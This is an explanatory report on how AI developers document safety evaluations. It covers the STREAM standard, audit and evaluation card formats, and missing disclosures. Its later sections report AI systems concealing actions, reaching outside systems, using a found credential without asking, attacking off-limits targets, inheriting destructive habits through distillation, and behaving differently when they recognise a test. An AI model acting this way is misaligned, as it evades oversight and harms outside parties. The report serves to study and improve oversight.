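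Language models also vary in their answers to the same question, so evaluators often run a test several times. In the STREAM specimen, a model averages 47.3 per cent but reaches 68.8 per cent in its best run. McCaslin and colleagues usually want to see both figures, because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer.

The same model can get different results under different scoring rules. Multiple-choice questions let a model guess, while strict marking of written answers can fail a correct one because it uses different units. If another language model marks the answers, it may favour those from its own family of models. Readers therefore need to know who or what graded the answers, and whether anybody checked the grades.

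Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools, attempts and extra training that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. It hardly mattered for the smile detector of 2018, which returned a number. In the specimen, the model averages 47.3 per cent in a standard set-up but reaches 63.7 per cent with extra supporting software, more computing time and five tries at each question, of which only the best counts. Another specimen, for a different test, treats a score below 60 per cent as strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous skill. Under a rule like that, only the score from the standard set-up would count as such evidence.

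A model whose safeguards make it refuse a question gets the same low mark as one that can't answer it, but an attacker may find a way round the refusal. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

Readers may think a score of 47 per cent is low if they don't know that human experts scored 40. They also need to know the conditions under which the experts were tested. If the experts had only ten minutes and no internet access, the comparison would make the model look more dangerous than it is. In the specimen, the experts are 15 scientists with doctorates, who have eight hours, internet access and bonuses for high scores.

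Readers also need to know which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer that picks the danger threshold after seeing the score can always set it just above that score. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name these results and to disclose whether they registered them in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories and covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) for chemical and biological dangers.

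| Category | Criteria | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and of what type, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and attempts |
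| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did and under what conditions, or why the developer made no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time available before release, and any disagreements |

Not every criterion applies to every test. Three apply only when people grade the answers and three others only when a model does, and the criteria also differ for tests with and without a human comparison. A single test therefore normally has to meet no more than 23. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only the required minimum and no points for falling short of that. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report good enough for independent scrutiny only if it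 fully meets every criterion that applies.

STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself, so a developer gets none for human scores that readers would have to look up in another paper. Because STREAM measures only the reporting, a developer could earn full marks for a frank account of a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

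### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), written by three of the standard's authors, applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Of 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report for some test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven even partly.

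Of the three companies, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria even partly, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Some gaps would take minutes to close, since the paper that introduced a benchmark often gives the number of questions and the experts' scores.

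Every report failed some of the most useful criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without an example, outsiders couldn't tell whether the questions tested knowledge of simple facts or the ability to plan a difficult procedure. So few questions also make the score imprecise, since a model that got 17 right would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 67 per cent.

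Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most, so the industry average was probably worse. They were also marking other people's reports against their own standard. To limit bias, two of them scored most of the tests independently before all three discussed the results, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They still expected reasonable people to disagree with some of the marks.

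Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 report, so it is unclear how this year's much longer cards would score. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities that November. It noted that Anthropic had described its testing environment, its use of model versions trained not to refuse, its human comparisons and its score thresholds. But this list doesn't show whether Anthropic gave enough detail on each.

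### One virology test in two versions

The clearest example from Reed and colleagues concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list. Its new model, o3, scored 59 per cent, the same as the earlier o1. A reader could easily conclude that o3 was no better at virology.

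SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, recommends a harder version of the test, in which the model has to identify every correct answer on the list. When SecureBio tested both models that way, the older model, o1, scored 35 per cent and the newer one, o3, scored 44 per cent. Both had scored 59 per cent on the easier version, which suggests that it failed to detect a real improvement.

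Guessing helps much more on the easier version, where only one of the five options is right. A model that guesses at random has a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly. If one or more of the options may be right, there are 31 possible answers, and the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI had used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. OpenAI had also disclosed that its version had single answers, and SecureBio published the recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But readers had no explanation of how the choice might affect the result. OpenAI did explain a similar choice for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to written answers.

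Reed and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. To show why human scores matter, they added experts' results to Google's chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three more. On the virology test, however, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did. A note below the chart mentions this, but a reader who looked only at the bars would overestimate Gemini.

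### A hundred thousand results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and used software to check each result for the basic settings needed to repeat the test. These include the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5 per cent of the results, counting each combination of model, benchmark and measure once. For tests of models working as agents, every result lacked the evaluation's plan and limits.

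Some of these gaps may come from the database. It takes many results from leaderboards and automatic converters, so a setting that a developer published in a long PDF might never have reached it. Still, across the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which the database had results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 per cent on average.

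For 98.2 per cent of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second measurement to check it against. Often that party was not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1 per cent of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8 per cent on safety benchmarks.

When several parties reported scores, the scores often differed, though how often depends on what one counts. They were more than 5 per cent apart for 7.2 per cent of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one source, and for 94 (51.9 per cent) of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported on one measure. The higher figure is probably the better guide for someone comparing two published scores, but it comes from a small sample. The 5 per cent threshold also ignores chance. On a test of 100 questions, two careful evaluators could get scores five points apart without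 either making a mistake.

### Three more formats and who uses them

A report could do well on STREAM without disclosing the terms on which outside testers worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for disclosing them. The format covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Developers could add this information to an existing system card.

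Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they covered each topic, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers evaluated, 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on selection and payment. Only three reports disclosed anything about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and even those tended to describe the people who took the test for the human comparison rather than the auditors.

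Documentation can also leave out information about the test itself. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Meta, lists 27 questions about a test's purpose, contents, scoring and known weaknesses. Its example factsheet for HumanEval, a programming test, notes that the test has only 164 problems, that models may have trained on them because they are public, and that the format of the prompt can change scores by 10 per cent. Many system cards could refer to the same factsheet, so each developer would not have to describe the test again. Under STREAM, however, a developer would get credit for such a reference only if its own report also included the important details.

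Both of these formats need somebody to fill them in. Software does most of this for Evaluation Cards, the format that Reuel and colleagues built on top of their database. It collects a benchmark's description, the settings of each run and basic facts about the model, displays them together and marks what is missing. Researchers can see the missing settings by name, while other readers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

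The software can show that a detail is missing but cannot supply it. It may still put some pressure on developers, because a model can appear on the site without its developer's cooperation. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the site, tells developers in *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* that their card is in effect a public measure of how clear and checkable their reporting is. It also treats any undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". That goes too far, since the developer may have forgotten the detail or the software may have missed it.

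Of these three formats, only Evaluation Cards are visibly in use, because the coalition produces them itself. In June 2026 the site had results from 31 organisations, but supplying results does not mean that an organisation has adopted the format. Reuel and colleagues were also working on integration with Hugging Face, whose template did much to spread the model card. No major developer appears to have published an Audit Card or an Eval Factsheet under that name. Reuel, who also co-wrote *Audit Cards*, and her colleagues describe most such formats as "proposals on paper".

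Governments have also begun to offer advice. The Canadian guide is part of a series by an international network of government AI institutes, and it links to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network has also written guidance on automated tests, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduced in July in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). A government-backed format might attract more users than one from a research paper. STREAM dates only from August 2025, so slow adoption is not yet good evidence of lock-in.

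### Why developers hold details back

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A full set of questions and answers about making weapons could serve as a manual, and an exact account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about evaluations by who should see it. The Forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to found. Under these tiers, developers would generally publish the research question, the main methods, the results on public benchmarks, the human scores and the study's limitations. They would share full descriptions of threats, detailed methods and most information on elicitation only with trusted experts, government agencies and other developers. An even smaller group would learn about specific weaknesses in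 a model, its training data and private test sets.

The Forum also recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with the dangerous details removed. None of the three reports from spring 2025 included one. Fear of misuse is a weak explanation for the omission, because OpenAI had published a redacted question in a study the year before.

It better explains the gaps on elicitation. Many experts wanted developers to publish these details, but the Forum found too little agreement to recommend it. As a compromise, it suggested disclosing the hours testers spent or the general methods they used. Readers would then know how much effort the testers made, but not whether they tried the right things.

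Some experts thought developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. But if a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Public reports could therefore become less informative as models become more dangerous.

Developers also worry about leakage, where later models train on test questions that have appeared online and score well from memory. According to the Canadian guide, evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by withholding a large share of the questions. That is a good reason not to publish a whole test, but a poor reason to leave out the number of questions, the scoring rule or the experts' results. Developers could also publish a single example question without giving away much of the test.

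Developers also often test and write up a model on a tight commercial schedule. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed described evaluations so chaotic that it was hard to measure the time and other resources they used. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, and they supply a three-page template that developers could reuse. They also want developers to disclose how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release, so that readers can tell whether the work was rushed.

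STREAM allows confidential review of details that are too sensitive to publish. A developer loses no marks for omitting them if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the public report. For example, a reviewer might read the full list of tricks that testers used against a model's safeguards and confirm that the testers had made a serious attempt to get past them.

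Outside review works only if readers can trust the reviewer. Developers decide whether to allow it, and the Frontier Model Forum describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate". A developer could choose a lenient reviewer, give it too little time or press it to leave out bad news.

SecureBio's published rules address some of these dangers. They build on AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside testers called the AI Evaluator Forum, and cover much of the same ground as Audit Cards. SecureBio discloses any funding, refuses payment that depends on the results and reports publicly if it had too little access. Developers see its report before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no right to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio leaves something out, it discloses whether the omission affects its conclusions. In April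 2026 SecureBio had eight days to test two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their biological content filters switched off. It published the dates, so readers can judge whether eight days was enough.

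## Safety properties the formats have no place for

A developer could describe every test perfectly and still leave out what its own staff did with the model before release. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to cover one model, which its maker would describe once, at release. None of those four assumptions holds for the leading models of 2026, though all of them suited the smile detector, which did one job, stayed the same until somebody trained a new version, and was of little use to criminals or in its makers' own work.

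A fact missing from a card may still be public elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, publishes separate reports on how criminals have used Claude, which readers can find by searching. Other facts are often not published anywhere, such as the names of the models that wrote part of a new model's training data.

### Habits inherited from another model

Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher", which costs much less than building the same skills from scratch. The student may also learn things its developer doesn't want, but a document about one model has no obvious place to name the teacher.

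In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a small language model on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer, until it deleted things by habit. That model then wrote plans for 400 harmless jobs, such as listing files. The researchers removed every plan that contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "clear" or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

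None of the remaining plans showed a destructive action. Yet on tasks such as dealing with a suspicious file, which it could also have archived or flagged for review, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. In a simulated environment where actions took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of its attempts, compared with 6.4 per cent for the original.

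The size of the effect is uncertain. Three training runs gave rates from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent, and Dang and colleagues had deliberately given the teacher a strong bias. They also used a second teacher that tended to choose reversible actions, and found that some of the increase came from training on this kind of plan, whatever the teacher's bias. That part of the increase disappeared when the agents could investigate a problem before acting, but the tendency to delete remained.

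The filter didn't prevent the transfer, though it was strict (in one run it kept only 64 of the 400 plans), and neither did having a language model check the plans. A developer who inspects the training data and finds nothing wrong therefore can't conclude that the student is safe. Knowing which model was the teacher would at least suggest what to test for.

Some models inherit much more from their teachers than others do, so the results of testing for inherited traits are hard to predict. An earlier experiment showed that a student model can pick up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers the teacher generated. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. One student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers,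 against 0.06 per cent for a control student, although its training data had nothing to do with politics. A classifier they trained to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing. But Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

Distillation without permission may be common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese labs of secretly harvesting Claude's answers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and claims that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) treats these claims as accusations, which is fair, since Anthropic competes with the companies it named. If Anthropic is right, anyone who builds on a recent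 Qwen model is partly building on Claude, and may have learned this from Qwen's competitor. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model. Such a model could then gain Claude's skills, and perhaps some of its flaws, without the protections.

The leading American cards give little more information about their own models. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI mentions "diverse datasets" and a filter that reduces personal information, but names no source. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among what Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Mythos 5. This information is missing from the public record as well as the cards, although European regulators can ask which models generated a developer's synthetic data.

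Chae and colleagues call this problem "hidden heritage", and much of their proposed safety card for open-weight models, which anyone can download, deals with it. A developer would name every model whose outputs shaped the new one, even if it had copied no part of that model. It would tick boxes to show how this happened, such as by writing training examples or grading answers, and what the other model may have influenced, such as skills, style or refusals. It would also estimate how much of the training data came from other models. In a separate part, it would state whether people or AI systems gave the feedback that taught the model how to behave. The card also warns that its safety findings don't automatically apply to modified versions, and says that the developers of those versions should test again and update or replace the card.

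A developer that doesn't know whether the training data included synthetic text can tick "unknown", which is more useful to a reader than a missing section. But a developer that had copied a rival's model against the rival's terms would be unlikely to disclose it. The safety card also describes a model only at release. Chae and colleagues did not design the card for closed models, such as Claude, that people use through the developer's own service.

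### The system around the model

Most people use an AI product rather than a bare model, and the parts around the model can greatly change its behaviour. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work, with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data, from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so the same instructions won't help every model equally.

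OpenAI published both sets of figures, but it ran many of the card's other safety tests without the surrounding safeguards. Those results are a better guide to what happens if those safeguards all fail than to what a customer will experience.

A single card can also cover products with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share a system card, but Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with extra precautions, while Mythos 5 went at first only to selected partners. A reader therefore needs to know which safeguards are switched on to tell what "the model" will do.

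A product may run on a different model from the one its documents describe. Anthropic accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and passing off the answers as Kimi's. If this is true, even an accurate Kimi model card would not have described the model that answered those requests.

The model card has no security section, although security is a main topic of IBM's FactSheet. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes adding one. It would cover who has access to the model, why somebody might attack it, how the developer protects it from theft and what security tests have found. Appel acknowledges that attackers could read this section too. The person writing the card also may not know the answers.

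Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the business software company Red Hat make a broader proposal in *Blueprints of Trust*. They complain that most system cards describe the model but leave out details such as access controls, logs and connections to other data. If an assistant that searches a company's files shows somebody a confidential document, the fault may lie in the file permissions rather than the model. Their Hazard-Aware System Card therefore starts with a blueprint that lists the system's models and traces how data moves between its parts.

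Red Hat has published a system card for its own customer chatbot, Ask Red Hat, and Microsoft's "transparency notes" for its Copilot products contain some of the same information. But Sidhpurwala and colleagues made several of the neglected parts optional, including the hosting platform and the design of any agents, so a company could adopt their format and still leave these out.

### Changes after the card comes out

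The original datasheet had a section on maintenance, whereas the model card had little more than a date and a version number for tracking changes. That is enough if every change produces a new version, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards around it at any time without releasing one.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed a safeguard that limited the model's help with building frontier AI models, and wrote that such safeguards "will not be visible to the user". A user who got a poor answer might not have known why. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed the safeguard to hand these requests to an Opus model and had rewritten the model's card to match.

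In the four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI corrected health scores in the model's card that had come from a misconfigured test and removed a chart that it thought might confuse people. It also added appendices on two more models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The change log records these edits, but nothing guarantees that other documents are updated to match. For example, the card's opening summary now includes a sentence directing readers to the limits of the alignment tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch-day version of that summary, lacks that sentence.

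Some cards also depend on judgements in earlier ones. In July Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 had no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. Anthropic raised that estimate in its August risk report, which is public in redacted form, and refers to the report in the Fable 5.1 card. But someone who had read only the July card would not have known to look for it.

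Red Hat's proposal would turn the card into a running record of flaws and fixes. Sidhpurwala and colleagues imagine a health chatbot that some users have prompted to give dangerous medical advice. The company gives the flaw a number, ASH-2025-0142, strengthens its filters and publishes version 1.3 of the card, which names the flaw and describes the fix. The software industry already tracks security flaws with public numbers, so buyers can check whether a product still has a known flaw.

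Software could produce much of this record automatically, but it can't log a hazard that nobody has noticed or admitted. Each company would also number its own hazards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that this could lead to duplicate numbers and misinformation, and would prefer a central body.

### Use inside the company

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it. In the July breach of Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together to conceal what they had done, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test machines connected to the internet.

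Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but each involved somebody else's systems, and the earliest dated from April. One of the models was an internal research model, which would never get a card from a company that writes them only for the models it releases.

The GPT-6 Astra card has a short section on internal use. Staff could use Astra as a coding agent only after it had passed alignment tests and gone through a period of restricted use. OpenAI encrypted the model's files and monitored all work in which Astra used tools, with alerts to people who could stop it. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet the new rules. These details are useful, but the section does not give dates, the number of users or a count of what the monitors found.

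Another part of the card estimates how Astra might behave inside the company. Using simulated tools, Astra redid the last step of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had earlier given to coding agents. A monitor flagged 34 results as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, Astra found a secret credential and used it without asking. The comparison is useful as a forecast, but it doesn't show what Astra did at OpenAI.

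Some of that record may never become public, since California collects its summaries of internal risks in confidence.

### Misuse after release

Before release, a developer can only guess how people will misuse a model. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps. In two weeks these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting beyond a quota. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so nobody could have spotted the fraud from a single exchange. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A test that gives a model one harmful request at a time would probably have missed this.

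Anthropic's threat intelligence report covers December 2025 to August 2026, with cases ranging from scams to weapons development. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026 and concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out by how they orchestrate AI rather than by their technical skill.

A card written at release can't contain facts like these, but the threat report is hard to connect to any particular card. For the hacking cases, Anthropic discloses only that attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It also chose the most notable cases, so readers can't tell how common misuse is or whether one model is misused more than another.

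Separate reports have advantages. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that no single report can satisfy everyone, because some readers want to know about the model, others about the whole system and others about the company. Government officials trying to recognise a new kind of attack have little use for benchmark scores, and an investor may mainly want to know who on the board is responsible for risk. But a researcher studying one model still needs a way to find what happened to it. The developer could, with little effort, link each card to a list of later incidents.

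### When the maker chooses the evidence

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, and the company's own tests support this. In one of them, Astra worked on extremely hard hacking problems and could have cheated by attacking an off-limits part of the test system, but it never tried. The UK AI Security Institute built a different simulation, in which the model appeared to have internet access after earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

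The two results are compatible because the tests differ and the institute gave no figure for the predecessor. Still, anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would probably have trusted the model too much. OpenAI deserves credit for including both.

Readers depend on the developer for this, and often for an accurate summary of what outside groups found. The day after publishing the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. The difference was probably a matter of timing, but readers can catch such differences only if the outside group publishes its own report, as SecureBio does.

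Unfavourable test results that never appear in any document are much harder to study. Unless a developer publishes a list of the tests it plans, outsiders can't tell which results are missing. Tang and colleagues found in interviews that some developers withhold information on purpose, but it is unknown how often the largest companies leave out a whole test because of its result.

### Models that recognise a test

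Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests in a test. It will probably refuse similar requests from customers if it refused because of the danger, but the score is a poor guide if it refused because it recognized that it was being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The 2018 template didn't need a field for it, because a smile detector can't tell a test photograph from any other.

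Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo also had only three days to run its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, and OpenAI included that conclusion in the card.

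Models are less likely to recognise more realistic tests, but they sometimes still do. When OpenAI reran staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work, which several models had done. After OpenAI excluded every task on which Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. Recognising the test, at least openly, therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

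A model may also recognise a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, these signs appeared in 6.8 per cent of the model's turns in conversation, whereas the model expressed awareness in only 1.1 per cent. Another 9.4 per cent were unclear. Counts based on written reasoning may therefore be much too low, and they could become less reliable. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning revealed misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did.

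It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic examined this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with that recognition. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with misuse, while most other results hardly changed. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company accepting that the model may therefore be more likely to help with misuse in real life than in tests.

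Anthropic also suggests another explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognises misuse, and that it would do so with real customers too. In that case the suppression weakened a real defence, and the original scores were fair. Mowshowitz thought it should not be hard to test which explanation is right.

The largest developers have begun to report whether their models show awareness of being tested, though no standard template has a field for it. Anthropic investigated this in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, and reported in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model expressed such awareness significantly more often than earlier models had. Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies' models, because some come from the models' written reasoning and others from their internal activity, and all depend on how realistic the tests were.

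The table compares four formats and lists other places where a reader might find the same facts.

| Property | Original model card | Safety card (Chae and colleagues) | Red Hat's proposal | Leading system cards | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that shaped the training data | No | Yes, by name | Partly: links to data records | Not named for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 | Rivals' accusations |
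| System around the model | No | Partly: tools and access | Yes, but some parts are optional | Partly: safeguards and monitoring | Product notes, such as Microsoft's |
| Changes after release | Date and version only | Date of last update | Yes, a version history | Change logs | Risk reports |
| Internal use before release | No | No | No | A short section for GPT-6 Astra | Incident reports; confidential summaries in California |
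| Misuse and incidents after release | No | No | Yes, once the company has fixed the flaw | Some incidents with earlier models | Threat intelligence reports |
| Findings that the maker may dislike | No | Partly: whether outsiders took part in testing | No | Findings of outsiders the maker chose | Outsiders' own reports |
| Recognition of tests | No | No | No | Yes, measured in different ways | Outsiders' own reports |

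## Whether early formats or company incentives explain the gaps

Most of the safety facts that are hard to find in today's cards were not part of the original model card template, which could explain the gaps. But companies also have reasons to withhold many of these facts, such as which rival's model produced their training data, so those gaps would exist whatever headings the template had.

### Why a company might leave things out anyway

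Some disclosures cost money and bring in no customers. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people who worked for AI developers. One of them, at a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Individual employees often have little incentive to write documentation either. After reviewing 21 empirical studies, Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, concluded that people who build AI often see documentation as less useful for promotion than product work, and that those who write it often do not benefit from it.

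Companies withhold other facts as commercial secrets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asked companies about 100 kinds of information and recorded their reasons for withholding it. For 27 of the 100, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with a model's design and a summary of its data, could help competitors work out its approach.

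Disclosure can also be dangerous. Google worried that people who knew the sources of its training data could poison them. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar problem with child abuse images, because a card that describes a model's protections helps responsible users choose a safe model but also helps offenders find an unprotected one.

Lawsuits also give companies a reason to disclose less. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a published list of training sources could help the next plaintiff. A detailed description of how a model should behave carries a similar risk, because a court could compare the model's behaviour with it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites this liability as a possible reason for companies to conceal such descriptions.

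The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts intellectual property, competition and security as legitimate reasons to limit information about training data. These reasons don't justify every omission. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that hiding a model's basic design protects little, since the general design is widely known.

### What each explanation predicts

| | If the format decides | If incentives decide |
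|---|---|---|
| Which topics are missing | Those without a heading | Those that are awkward or costly, with or without a heading |
| Differences between companies | Small | Large, depending on customers, rivals and legal risks |
| Changes over time | Few, until somebody changes the template | Many, as competition, politics and law change |
| Response to a direct question | Most companies answer | Companies still avoid awkward questions |

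Differences between companies are more informative than similarities, because an omission shared by every developer could come from either a common template or a common fear of being sued.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best evidence on differences comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since October 2023. Companies get one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

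The researchers asked 23 companies to write a report answering every question about their main model, and seven did. For six others, the researchers compiled reports from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

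The index counts information wherever a company has published it, so a company doesn't lose a point just because its card has no suitable heading. This makes the index a useful check on whether early formats explain the gaps. But all indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for testing its model's risks before release.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. These averages are not directly comparable because only nine of the 2025 indicators were unchanged from the year before. Another 55 were new, and the rest were revised, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for almost any clear description of what its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

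The set of companies also changed between 2024 and 2025. The nine included in both years fell by about 6 points on average, while the overall average fell by 17, partly because the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Main customers | Who wrote the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Businesses | Company |
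| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Both | Researchers |
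| Midjourney | 14 | New | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Both | Researchers |

Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, earning 15 per cent of the available points on average. They earned 25 per cent on how much people use their models and for what, 26 per cent on computing power, and 29 per cent on the model's users and effects. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in building their models. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Companies scored much higher on release and on rules for users, at 69 per cent each.

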